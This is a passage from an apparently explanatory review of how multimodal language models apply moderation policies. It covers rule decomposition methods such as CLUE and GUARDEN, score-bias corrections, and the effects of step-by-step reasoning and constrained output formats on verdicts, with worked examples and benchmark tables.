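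That general impression causes many false alarms. When Kim and colleagues gave Gemma 4 the full text of Meta's rules, it reported violations that weren't there in 40.1% of the image–rule pairs for hateful conduct and 52.8% for dangerous organisations. When the same model worked within a system that breaks each rule into small factual checks, the rates fell to 3.0% and 7.8%. The researchers think that the moral language of the full rules biases the model towards finding a violation, and that neutral checks, such as whether a particular symbol is present, remove that bias. Blood or injury in an image had a similar effect, leading to false violations in 20.3% of cases with the full rules and 7.2% with the small checks.

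Splitting 14 rules into three preconditions each produces 42 questions per image. CLUE reduces this number with a relevance filter based on an image–text encoder, a model that gives a picture and a sentence similar vectors when they match. The filter compares the image's vector with each rule's vector and drops the rules with low similarity. Wang and colleagues report that it removed 67% of the rules while keeping 96.6% of those that the images actually broke. In this example, that leaves about 14 questions. The filter also drops about 3.4% of the broken rules, so the multimodal model never checks for those violations.

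A list of preconditions can join conditions only with "and", but many real rules also contain alternatives and exceptions. GUARDEN, a system built by Kim and colleagues, turns a rule into a logical formula made of "and", "or" and "not". A language model proposes a way to split the rule, and a second call scores the proposal and returns comments. This repeats until every part describes either one object with a property or a relation between two objects. Software for detecting objects, reading text and estimating depth then checks each image for those objects and relations.

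The UK's advertising code provides an example. Since 2022, a gambling advertisement has broken the code if it appeals strongly to under-18s, unless the advertiser has taken steps to limit the harm. GUARDEN compiles this into the following formula:

violation = (the character OR the text OR the whole advertisement appeals strongly to under-18s) AND NOT (the advertiser took mitigating steps)

Kim and colleagues tested formulas compiled from a newer and an older advertising rule on a case based on a real online-casino advertisement with a cartoon mascot. The formula for the newer rule indicated a violation. The formula for the older rule, which prohibited only advertisements that appealed more to children than to adults, indicated no violation. Both results matched the regulator's ruling.

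GUARDEN's formula preserves the logic of a rule but leaves some vague terms in place, such as "appeals strongly to under-18s", which is no more objective than "suggestive". CLUE replaces vague terms but simplifies the logic. Neither can check a fact that the image doesn't show. For instance, an advertiser might try to keep an advertisement away from children only through settings on an advertising platform.

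### Correcting the label-token score

CLUE needs a reliable way to turn the model's answers into decisions, but Wang and colleagues found two biases in the label-token score. First, the wording of a question can make "Yes" more or less likely regardless of what the picture contains. Second, the model can infer one thing from another that often accompanies it. For example, a picture of a person with a bare upper body can get a high score on a question about bare buttocks even when the person is fully covered below the waist, because bare upper bodies and bare buttocks often appear together in training images.

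CLUE handles both biases by comparing scores. Write M(x, c) for the label-token score of image x on precondition c. The first comparison subtracts the score that the model gives to the same question with no image:

d₁ = M(x, c) − M(no image, c)

The second subtracts the score for a copy of the image, x′, from which software has removed what the paper calls the centric region:

d₂ = M(x, c) − M(x′, c)

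This catches the error about clothing only if the region removed is the one the question is about. A large difference means the model's "Yes" depends on what the picture shows there, so the precondition counts as met.

An illustrative calculation shows how this works. Suppose the developer counts a precondition as met if both differences exceed 0.30 and as not met if either is below 0.10, and has the model reason about anything in between. A photograph shows a bare-chested man in trousers, and the question is whether his buttocks are unclothed. The score is 0.70 for the full photograph, 0.20 with no image and 0.65 with his hips blanked out:

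d₁ = 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50

d₂ = 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05

The first difference is large because the picture raised the score. But the second is below 0.10 because the score barely depends on the man's hips. The precondition therefore isn't met, though the software would have counted it as met with a plain cutoff of 0.5.

The correction can also help when a score is too low, as many of InternVL2-76B's scores for fatal injuries were. Suppose an image of such an injury scores 0.45, the question alone scores 0.05, and the image with the wound blanked out scores 0.08. The original score exceeds the other two by 0.40 and 0.37, so the precondition is met even though the original score is below 0.5.

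On InternVL2-8B, a smaller model in the same family, the correction raised accuracy from 66.6% to 87.4%. It adds fairly little computation. The score without an image is the same for every post, so software can compute it once for each question and store it, but the blanked-out copy needs another pass through the model for each image. Using the blanked-out copy could also cause misses. If two people in a picture are injured and the software blanks out only one, the score may stay high, which would make d₂ small even though the precondition is met.

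### How well CLUE works

Wang and colleagues tested the whole method, CLUE, on about 1,400 generated images. With InternVL2-76B, CLUE reached an F1 of 0.949, compared with 0.846 for the best baseline using the same model. The baselines included both direct answers and answers with reasoning.

An image generator drew the test images to fit the same objective rules that CLUE applied, so the rules are right about those images by construction. The test can therefore show that the model recognises the conditions in the rules, which CLUE evidently helps with, but not whether the rules still match what a platform wanted to prohibit. Such a dataset wouldn't include, for example, an image that is suggestive but doesn't meet the angle condition.

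In September 2026, Kim and colleagues provided a more independent test. Their images are also generated, but in three of the four subject areas they depict cases from public records: restaurant inspections in Chicago, building violations in New York and rulings on British advertisements. The labels for these cases therefore come from inspectors and regulators. For the fourth area, content on social platforms, the researchers used a language model to write 50 cases based on Meta's rules. They ran CLUE and several other methods with Gemma 4. The table gives F1 scores as percentages, and an answer counts as correct only if it identifies the right rule. In CompAgent, a model chooses image-analysis tools based on the rules.

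| Method | Food | Construction | Platform content | Advertising | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rules in the prompt | 45.4 | 78.6 | 26.6 | 57.1 | 51.9 |
| CLUE | 71.7 | 72.1 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 61.5 |
| CompAgent | 77.9 | 80.6 | 59.5 | 53.7 | 67.9 |
| GUARDEN | 84.4 | 86.4 | 69.0 | 74.9 | 78.7 |

CLUE beat the plain prompt by a wide margin on food and platform content but lost to it on construction and advertising. In both of those areas, the published recall and F1 scores imply that CLUE had lower precision than the plain prompt, at roughly 62% against 87% on construction and 37% against 57% on advertising. This would happen if splitting the rules had removed their exceptions, because an advertisement that an exception permits would still meet every precondition on the list. On Kim and colleagues' index of how well each method handles the most complex rules, CLUE scored 9.4 for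 advertising and the plain prompt scored 67.1.

The comparison is limited because the researchers tested their own system against others they had adapted to a new task, and CLUE was designed for a different kind of model and rules. GUARDEN's lead also can't be attributed to logic alone, because it uses object detection, depth estimation and text recognition, which CLUE mostly lacks. CompAgent has visual tools too and still scored about 11 points lower than GUARDEN, so tools probably don't explain the whole lead. Testing a version of GUARDEN with the same tools but a flat list of conditions would show how much the logic contributes.

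### Combining the answers

Under most policies, a post is unsafe if it breaks any rule, and under CLUE, it breaks a rule only if it meets every precondition of that rule. Errors build up differently at each step.

Suppose a policy has 14 rules and the model wrongly finds a violation of each one in 2% of innocent images. If the errors are independent, the share of innocent images that it flags under at least one rule is

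1 − 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.25

With a false positive rate of 2% per rule, the rules together flag a quarter of all innocent images. To keep the combined rate at 5%, each rule would need a rate below 0.4%.

With preconditions, the danger is missed violations. If a rule has three preconditions and the model detects each of them 95% of the time, it catches

0.95³ ≈ 0.86

or 86% of the violations. A relevance filter that keeps 96.6% of the applicable rules lowers this to about 83%. If 1% of posts are harmful, the two effects together mean that only about 3% of flagged posts really are.

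Real errors are rarely independent. A bloody but harmless image from a film might trigger the rules on violence, self-harm and animal cruelty all at once. When false alarms overlap like this, the total false-alarm rate is lower than 25%. Within a single rule, however, overlapping errors make false alarms more likely. A bare torso that misleads the model on one precondition may mislead it on the next, so requiring three conditions prevents fewer false alarms than it would if the errors were independent. A developer can measure the real rates only by running the complete set of rules on labelled posts.

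OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* illustrates how hard it is for a model to apply several policies correctly at once. In its text-only test of October 2025, a model received several policies in one prompt and got credit only if its verdict was correct on all of them. The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was fully correct on 46.3% of the items and GPT-5 with reasoning on 43.2%. A model can score this low and still do well on each policy. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, an accuracy of about 93% on each would give similar scores.

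Some methods combine the answers to several questions, so no single "Yes" decides the result. *QGuard* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) screens requests to chatbots, including requests that contain images. It asks a multimodal model a set of yes/no questions about different kinds of harm and takes the probability of "Yes" for each. It then combines these probabilities into one risk score, using PageRank to weight the questions, and blocks the request if the score exceeds a threshold. Developers can cover a new kind of attack by adding or changing questions, without any training.

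A combined score is less sensitive to a stray false alarm, but it can hide a violation. If a request scores 0.95 on one question and 0.05 on seven others, a plain average gives 0.16, although the request is almost certainly harmful in one respect. Weighting the questions helps only if the important one has a large weight. Taking the highest score would give 0.95, but false alarms would again accumulate across the questions. Averaging suits questions that all provide evidence of the same harm, but when any one of several harms is enough to remove a post, each harm needs its own threshold.

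### One rule at a time or all together?

A developer can also ask about all the rules in a single prompt and let the model combine them. This is cheaper, but it changes the verdicts. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, using 500 text-only chatbot conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's specification of how its models should behave. In one conversation, a user asked about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old, and the chatbot said this was generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when the prompt contained only that rule, but found no violation when it contained all 57.

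The six models in the study showed the same tendency. With two rules, the verdict on the whole set contradicted the separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations. With all 57 rules, it did so in 40% to 80%. Some of this increase could come from accumulated false alarms, because each separate question is another chance for a mistaken "Yes". But the researchers also compared verdicts on the same rule when it was checked alone and when it was checked among others, which accumulation can't affect. The verdicts differed significantly for between 65% and 79% of the rules, and the model was nearly always more lenient when the rule was checked among others.

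The study doesn't show that the more lenient judgments are wrong, because it has no correct answers to compare them against. Many of the largest shifts were also in rules about style, such as "Be warm", where a strict reading of the rule on its own may be less sensible. But the researchers also found the shift in rules that are supposed to be absolute, where it is more worrying. In moderation, a ban on sexual images of children shouldn't become weaker because it is listed with rules on spam and rudeness.

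Requiring a verdict on each rule before the overall verdict reduced the contradictions for three of the six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, but increased them for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer-30B. When models listed their verdicts in one reply, they combined them almost perfectly. The individual verdicts had already shifted, so combining them more accurately wouldn't help. For the few rules where a miss is most serious, a separate prompt is safer, provided the developer also measures its false alarms.

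If all the categories go into one prompt, their order can matter. Tech Policy Press' *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, a guide by practitioners, compares the categories to a series of sieves, where a post that fits one category doesn't pass through to the next. It advises ordering the categories by how often matching posts are likely to appear. It also recommends headings, lists and bold type for key terms, both where the policy defines them and wherever they recur. This advice comes from experience rather than a controlled experiment, so it is worth testing on each model. The sieve effect also suggests a risk in ordering by frequency. If "harassment" comes before "threats" because it is more common, a death threat full of insults may be labeled harassment and miss the urgent queue for threats. A policy can prevent this by stating which category wins when a post fits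 two.

### Past decisions as a substitute for rules

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GUARDEN can reason only from explicit rules, while human moderators also reason from precedent. Moderators might learn from past decisions what a platform means by "suggestive," without anyone having to define it.

Majumdar and colleagues tested this in their September 2026 Bluesky study. They tried three ways of choosing the ten past decisions per label and added ten safe posts to them. Prototypical examples did better than the alternatives on random posts. The table compares these examples with the full written policy on the random sample. The last row shows Bluesky's own moderation service.

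| System | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | Policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 | Examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's service | Its own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Giving Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 examples changed their behaviour considerably, though their F1 scores stayed similar. Both models found many more of the unsafe posts but raised more false alarms, flagging 7% to 8% of a sample in which fewer than 3% of the posts were unsafe. They may have flagged too many because the examples included ten posts for every label but only ten safe ones, which makes violations look typical. More safe examples, especially borderline ones, might correct this. Written rules can state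 the boundary between safe and unsafe posts directly, as Bluesky's detailed rules do by exempting excited swearing.

The better form of guidance depends on what happens to the flagged posts. A recall of 0.92 may be worth the extra work if human moderators review them all. But if software removes posts automatically, Gemma 4's precision of 0.31 would mean that 69% of removals were mistakes.

*Case as Judge* (2026) removes the policy text from the decision, on the grounds that small changes in a policy's wording can alter verdicts on unchanged posts. Its software searches a library of past cases for ones that resemble the new post. Each case that meets its own stored similarity threshold counts as one vote for its current label, and no language model classifies the post after that. Changing the policy then means relabeling cases instead of rewriting a prompt.

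This makes decisions stable and easy to trace, but similarity is unreliable for identifying some hateful content. For example, the skunk meme and its harmless version with roses have exactly the same words. A system that relies on similarity would need both hateful and harmless cases like these, and thresholds tight enough to tell them apart.

### Having a model write the policy

Language models can also draft the rules. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (April 2026) describes DPR, a system that starts with a brief summary of a subject area. A language model repeatedly queries a search engine, extracts rules from what it finds and groups them by key phrases into an indexed policy. Another model then uses this policy to classify content.

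The researchers tested DPR in a multimodal setting and on an OpenAI text benchmark covering five subject areas. On the text benchmark, two small models classified content better with DPR's policies than with definitions alone or a few labelled examples. Across both settings, DPR's policies were competitive with expert-written policy sections in several areas and beat policies from a general-purpose research system.

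These results suggest that DPR is useful for a first draft. A search can show how laws and other platforms usually define harassment, but not whether a particular platform wants to allow nudity in art. The text benchmark may also overstate how well the method works, since it covers common categories of harm that many public policies describe. A niche community with unusual rules would be a harder test.

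Models can revise existing rules too. Liao and colleagues built a system called RuleForge, in which one model searches for cases where the rules are ambiguous and another rewrites the rules to resolve them. To measure ambiguity, a panel of judges considers each case, here the same model with twelve different instructions on how to interpret rules. If all twelve agree, the ambiguity is zero, and it rises as their verdicts diverge. RuleForge looks for the set of rules C that minimises

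(ambiguity of the most ambiguous case under C) + λ × (departure of C from the original intent)

where λ sets how heavily a change of meaning counts. Without the second term, the easiest way to remove all disagreement about "suggestive" images would be to delete the rule.

The researchers ran the system ten times and kept the two sets of rules with the best training results. On 500 new conversations, these sets made the verdicts on single rules and on the whole set agree in 17.8% and 21.4% of cases where they had previously conflicted, and created new conflicts in 4.0%. Both sets had gained rules stating priorities and exemptions that the model previously had to work out itself. A person writing a moderation policy can add such rules without using the system. However, a language model also scored how far the revised rules departed from the original intent, and the researchers advise that people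 check every revised set before using it.

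## Does asking the model to reason step by step improve its verdicts?

A developer can prompt the model to label content straight away, or to first write out its reasoning about the case step by step (also called chain of thought). In experiments, this reasoning has improved some verdicts, worsened others, and made nearly all of them much slower.

### Before the label or after it

A language model writes from left to right, and each token depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, a study of hateful memes, write this as a product:

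P(reply) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the meme and the prompt, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply. When the model writes its reasoning first, the label depends on all of that reasoning, but an explanation written after the label cannot change the label.

Suppose a model that has to answer at once gives the skunk meme a 40% chance of "Yes, this is an insult". When it reasons first, it works out in 70% of its attempts that the smell refers to the person addressed, and then answers "Yes" 95% of the time. In the other 30% it treats the picture and the caption separately and answers "Yes" only 10% of the time. Its overall chance of a correct answer is

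0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.695

Reasoning can also make verdicts worse. If the model made the connection in only 20% of its attempts, the chance would fall to 0.27, lower than with an immediate answer.

In the classic test of whether reasoning should come before or after the answer, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave Google's LaMDA model school maths problems (*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*). Reasoning before the answer helped, but reasoning after it did about as well as no reasoning. So did a row of dots before the answer, which gave the model extra computation but no intermediate steps to build on. The gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. Models have improved greatly since then, so the size threshold is out of date,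 but the effect of order follows from how models generate text.

An explanation written after the label can't affect the label, but asking for one can still have an indirect effect, because the model processes the request as part of the prompt before answering.

A prompt that asks for step-by-step work but allows only "Yes" or "No" as output, like the template shown earlier, can be followed only if the model can reason before it replies. Many recent models have a thinking mode that lets them do this. If a model lacks this mode or has it turned off, it has to skip the steps or break the format.

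*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026), a text-only moderation benchmark, has a subtler version of the problem in its prompts. The instructions forbid explanations, yet the required output includes a reason of up to 20 words. The reason comes after the labels and before a confidence score, so it can influence the confidence but not the labels. Putting the reason first would let it influence the labels too. *MIND* (2025), a study of harmful memes, uses that order, with a reply that starts with "Thought:" and ends with "Answer:".

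### Mixed results from prompting

*MIND* reports that this format worked better than direct classification for its baseline models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In January 2025, Wang and colleagues found mostly the opposite. As a baseline for CLUE, their method of splitting rules into preconditions, they gave four models a whole image policy. Step-by-step reasoning raised F1 for one model and lowered it for the other three, including LLaVA-v1.6-34B, whose score fell from 0.705 to 0.410.

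Newer models have produced mixed results too. Dong and colleagues tested two 2025 models, DeepSeek-v3.1 and GLM-4.5, with thinking mode on and off. One task was to list every violation in a text that may contain several, such as a racist insult. The other was to apply unusual rules, such as those of an esports chat that permits most insults but forbids insults about gender. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested how models classify images when the policy changes, using its own benchmark, PolicyShiftBench. The benchmark includes pairs of policies that give the same image opposite correct labels, and the Policy Shift Score (PSS) is the share of these pairs for which the model gets both labels right.

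| Model | Task | Measure | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | Images, whole policy | F1 | 0.705 | 0.410 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | Text, list every violation | Macro F1 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| GLM-4.5 | Text, list every violation | Macro F1 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | Text, unusual rules | F1 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GLM-4.5 | Text, unusual rules | F1 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Images, changing policies | PSS | 18.6 | 29.8 |

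Dong and colleagues recommend that developers turn thinking off for rule-based moderation, because open-ended reasoning can lead a model away from the literal instructions. Their results on the first task support this. With thinking on, DeepSeek found a smaller share of the violations in each unsafe text (63% instead of 86%) and cleared slightly fewer of the safe texts (94% instead of 97%). Since both kinds of error increased, the model hadn't simply become stricter or more lenient.

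DeepSeek-v3.1 was one of the three models whose votes produced the benchmark's labels, so its score may partly measure agreement with itself, which could favour whichever mode it used for labelling. GLM-4.5 had no part in the labelling, and its score fell by less.

The advice also fits the second task poorly, which is closer to what a platform needs when it writes its own policy. On that task, thinking raised DeepSeek's score by five points and lowered GLM's by two. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also improved with thinking on PolicyShiftBench. A plausible explanation for these gains is that a model answering immediately relies on its usual idea of harm, and working through the text of the rule gives it a chance to depart from that idea. But even with thinking on, the Qwen model failed on about 70% of the pairs.

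For a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, thinking raised PSS but lowered F1. This can happen because PSS counts the pairs in which both verdicts are right, while F1 depends on how many violations the model catches and how many false alarms it raises. Suppose a model judges 100 images, each under one policy that forbids it and one that allows it. If the model flags everything, it gets no pair right, so its PSS is 0, but it catches all 100 violations with 100 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Suppose that with reasoning it gets 20 pairs right, flags another 20 images under both policies and clears the remaining 60 under both. Its PSS rises to 20, but it now catches only 40 violations, and its F1 drops to 0.50. F1 alone would not show that the model had begun to respond to the policy.

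The effect on running time is easier to predict. On PolicyShiftBench, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B took about 13 seconds per item with thinking and 0.12 seconds without it. At those speeds, a million posts processed one after another would take about 150 days instead of 33 hours. In the study by Dong and colleagues, DeepSeek's average time rose from 10 to 70 seconds, and GLM's from 5 to 11.

### Structured procedures: U-CoT+ and SAFE-MEME

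Instead of telling the model to "think step by step" and leaving the steps up to it, a prompt can give it a procedure to follow. In Pan and colleagues' method, U-CoT+, a text-only model reasons through a description of the meme using guidelines written for the dataset, then gives its label. They aimed to make small text-only models usable for a task that normally requires a multimodal model.

The method's large gain on the COVID-19 memes of HARM-C came from the guidelines. When Qwen2.5-14B reasoned without them, it did little better than guessing, probably because it couldn't work out what the annotators had counted as harmful. The experiment doesn't show how much reasoning adds once the guidelines are there, because it didn't include a run in which the model had the guidelines but answered immediately.

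*Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for U-CoT+ and other methods that need no training. With the same 14-billion-parameter model, U-CoT+ has a macro F1 of 72.4 on Hateful Memes, 79.9 on the misogynous memes of MAMI and 71.4 on PrideMM, a set of memes about LGBTQ+ people. It beats LoReHM and MIND, two systems built on 34-billion-parameter LLaVA models, on both datasets for which all three have scores. ALARM, which uses a 72-billion-parameter multimodal model, scores higher, with 75.8 on Hateful Memes and 81.3 on MAMI. A text description evidently preserves most of what a model needs to judge these memes.

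In one version of *SAFE-MEME* (2024), the system reasons by answering a series of questions about the meme before it chooses between explicit hate, implicit hate and no hate. A second version, SAFE-MEME-H, sorts memes through a hierarchy of categories instead. Both versions involve training, so they are evidence about the procedures rather than about zero-shot prompting.

On the project's main dataset, the best question-and-answer variant and the best hierarchical variant had nearly the same macro F1, at 0.539 and 0.546. The question-and-answer variant scored 0.571 on implicit hate and 0.494 on explicit hate, which is surprising because explicit hate should be easier to recognise. On a companion dataset of confounders, near-copies whose meaning depends on a small change, the question-and-answer version did better in all three categories. Questions might help most there because a model has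 to notice exactly how the picture changes the meaning of the words. But the two versions were also built and trained differently, so the procedure may not be the only cause.

The system beat the best open-source baseline by 4.7% in macro F1 but trailed GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. A procedure can make up for some of a small model's weaknesses, but a stronger model may not need it.

### Trained models often do better without reasoning

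Comparisons are cleaner with trained models, because researchers can train the same model twice, once to reason and once to give only the label. Xu and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small multimodal model. The table gives macro F1 scores.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training (zero-shot) | 62.0 | 57.4 | 64.2 |
| Trained to explain, then label | 65.2 | 68.6 | 66.8 |
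| Trained to give only the label | 71.1 | 77.0 | 74.4 |
| ProKDA | 80.2 | 78.1 | 75.7 |

The label-only version beat the explaining version by six to eight points on every dataset. Xu and colleagues think that learning to explain and learning to label interfere with each other. Most of the training effort goes into imitating the explanations, because an explanation has many tokens and a label has only one or two. Their own method, ProKDA, separates the two goals. The model first learns background knowledge about the memes, then trains on giving short verdicts, and finally trains on the cases it was uncertain about. Explanations may therefore be more useful as background training material than as part of each answer, although the extra round on uncertain cases could account for some of the gain.

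Mei and colleagues found the same disadvantage and looked for its cause in the explanations, which often named the wrong target or the wrong rule. They trained a model on a policy manual with detailed labels first, and only later on yes/no verdicts. They also rewarded explanations that left the model both confident and correct, measuring confidence by the entropy of the verdict that follows an explanation:

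H = −Σ p(label) × ln p(label)

The entropy is 0.69 when an explanation leaves the model evenly split between "Yes" and "No", and 0.20 when it leaves the model 95% confident in one answer. Training also penalised confident mistakes, since a bad explanation can make the model very confident too. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 81.1 on Hateful Memes, about one point more than RA-HMD, the best earlier system that labels memes directly. Reasoning can therefore improve verdicts, but this small gain took specialised training.

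The most tightly controlled comparison covers text only. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained a Llama model of about a billion parameters on the same 127,465 examples with and without the reasoning. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. The result may not hold for a large model that has learned to reason on hard problems.

A second study, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), compared two guard models that accept images. The reasoning model, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, writes about 238 tokens and takes about 10 seconds per verdict. Na's own ResponseGuard-2B gives a score in 68 milliseconds, plus another 88 if there is an image. ResponseGuard-2B was slightly better at judging chatbot replies, with an F1 of 77.3 against 76.6, but the reasoning model was better at judging users' requests, with an F1 of 78.7 against 75.9.

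Most of that second gap came from images. On a set of harmful images, the category closest to social media moderation, the reasoning model scored 70.9 and the other model 65.5. Na suspects that both models are limited by how well they process images, since the reasoning model directed only about 6% of its attention to the image when it gave its verdict, compared with 47% if its attention had been spread evenly. But poor image processing in both models wouldn't explain why the reasoning model did better. The two also have different base models, so the cause of the gap remains unclear.

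*PolicyShiftGuard* describes a model that usually answers within five tokens, giving "false" or "true" with a category code. Its 7-billion-parameter version has a PSS of 72.1, compared with 4.8 for its base model and 29.8 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with thinking on. Training on changing policies evidently helped much more than thinking did. The base model lacked this training, so the comparison doesn't show that short answers caused the gain.

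Reasoning also makes the label-token score, the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", less useful. Once the model has written that a meme is hateful, "Yes" is almost certain to follow. In Na's study of image guards, 99.8% of the reasoning model's scores were practically 0 or 1, which leaves no useful threshold to adjust. When false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless items in the text-only study, a reasoning guard caught 10.1% of the harmful items and a small label-only classifier caught 44.8%. A low false-alarm rate matters on a platform where nearly all posts are harmless. A developer could recover a graded score by running the reasoning ten times and taking the share of "Yes" verdicts, but at 10 seconds a run this would take 100 seconds of computation per post.

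### What a stated reason is worth

Even if step-by-step reasoning doesn't improve the label, it leaves a record that moderators can read. The record's value depends on whether the stated reason influenced the verdict.

Chowdhury and colleagues examined the justifications that four older models gave for their verdicts on memes. GPT-4o mini correctly flagged a racist meme about Black children, but its justification misread a neutral meme format and missed the racism. Another model's verdict on a misogynistic meme about feminists was also right for the wrong reason. An accuracy score counts both as successes. They also describe over-reaction to keywords, in which a sensitive word sways the verdict whatever the meme means. These selected examples can't show how often such errors happen, but they show why a correct label isn't evidence of a correct reading. A model that flagged the skunk meme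 because of the word "smell" would also flag the harmless version with roses.

Reasoning written before the label doesn't necessarily cause the verdict either. In Na's text-only study, a simple classifier could predict the "harmful" verdict from the model's internal state early in the reasoning, about as confidently as at the end. Na also had the models write fresh reasoning for the same items. The verdict changed on about 5% of inputs in the text-only study, and on 2.5% of text items and 7.8% of images in the later study. Alone, this second test is weak evidence that reasoning is superfluous, because sound reasoning would also lead to the same verdict every time.

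A more direct test is to change the verdict and see how the reasoning changes. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, did this by adjusting a text model's internal activations along a direction associated with agreement. When they steered the model towards a false answer about alphabetical order, it justified the claim that "ice" comes before "house" by stating that "i" comes before "h". The adjustment changed answers whether the model reasoned before or after answering. Because the tasks weren't moderation and the adjustment was artificial, the experiment shows that a model can build reasons to fit a verdict, not that it usually does.

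An auditor can check the claims in a model's rationale, including whether the model read the caption correctly, identified the right target, and cited a rule that exists and applies. To test whether a stated reason affected the verdict, the auditor can change only that feature of the post and run the model again. If the rationale attributes the verdict to a word in the caption, but the verdict stays the same after the auditor replaces that word, the explanation is at best incomplete.

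Rationales can also show what models disagree about. Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 to justify their verdicts on Bluesky posts and quote the policy. The models relied on more similar rules when they agreed (a rank correlation of 0.82) than when they disagreed (0.58). When Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. Identifying the disputed clause in this way would help someone handling an appeal.

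The model's explanation wouldn't settle the appeal, though. Two of the researchers agreed little on which model had supported its verdict better (kappa 0.25). In disputes over rudeness, they agreed on which verdict was better supported in 60% of cases, but on which verdict was better in only 40%. A persuasive explanation can accompany the wrong decision, so a person reviewing an appeal should probably look at the post before reading the model's reasons.

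A platform doesn't have to generate a rationale for every post. The guard model of Singh and colleagues makes reasoning traces optional, and Na suggests producing explanations only on request. An explanation produced after the decision can help a user understand which rule is at issue, but it can't have influenced the decision, and the platform shouldn't present it as if it had.

### When a procedure helps

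A written procedure is most likely to help when the verdict requires several steps that the model wouldn't reliably take all at once. Na expects reasoning to be useful for policies with several stages, rules that combine conditions, and cases that require looking something up. An advertising rule with an exception is a good candidate because the model has to establish the violation and then check whether the exception applies. A policy that allows content the model would normally flag is another. Recognising a well-known extremist symbol in a clear photograph doesn't require several steps, and if the model can't make out the symbol, further reasoning about the rule won't help.

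The reasoning steps should refer to the platform's own criteria, as U-CoT+'s guidelines do, and the model should give its label last. A fair test uses the same labelled posts and identical policy text with and without the steps, and compares misses and false alarms separately.

Reasoning only about unclear cases, as CLUE does, keeps most of the speed. Na found that a fast guard's error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% when the half of its cases it was least confident about were set aside. At the speeds Na measured, passing half of all text items to the reasoning model would take about 5.1 seconds per item on average, and passing a tenth would take about 1.1 seconds. This helps only if the slower model does better on the difficult cases, which a developer can check by having both models label a sample of them.

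## What does restricting the output format do to the answer?

A moderation system needs a label that software can act on. A developer can restrict the model's output in four ways to get one.

| Restriction | How it works | If the model would have written something else |
|---|---|---|
| One word or letter | The prompt asks for it | The reply may break the rule |
| JSON or a similar format | The prompt asks for named fields | The reply may break the format or contain an invalid value |
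| Constrained decoding | Software blocks every token that would break the format | The model still produces a valid label |
| Label probabilities | Software reads the probabilities of the label tokens, and the model writes nothing | The labels still get scores |

The text-only study *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses a typical single-letter prompt, which defines hate speech, lists "A) Yes" and "B) No" and ends with "Answer with a single letter (A or B)." *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for guard models that accept text, images, audio and video, requires answers in TOML, a simple format for configuration files, with one field for "safe" or "unsafe" and another for the category of harm.

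Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, used written hate speech to test systems that can only choose among fixed answers. One of them, SemIf, reads the probabilities of the permitted answer tokens from an unmodified open model. Another, the commercial model Jev, had a macro F1 of 0.960 on HateCheck's short test posts. GPT-6 Sol, which returned constrained JSON, scored 0.976, but Jev cost about 97% less to run. At least on short texts, a system that can't write freely can come close to one of the best general-purpose models.

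### How constrained decoding changes the probabilities

At each step, constrained decoding sets the probability of every invalid token to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to one. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the formula. If p(v) is the model's original probability for token v, the new probability is

q(v) = p(v) / Z for a valid token, and 0 for any other

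where Z is the sum of the original probabilities of all valid tokens.

Suppose a model puts 80% on the start of a refusal, 15% on "not hateful" and 5% on "hateful", and each label is a single token. Only the two labels are valid, so Z is 0.20:

q("not hateful") = 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75

q("hateful") = 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25

The software returns "not hateful" with an apparent confidence of 75%, although the model had assigned that answer a probability of only 15%. A refusal was by far the most likely reply, but the output doesn't show this. If the post is hateful, the platform has cleared it without anyone knowing about the likely refusal.

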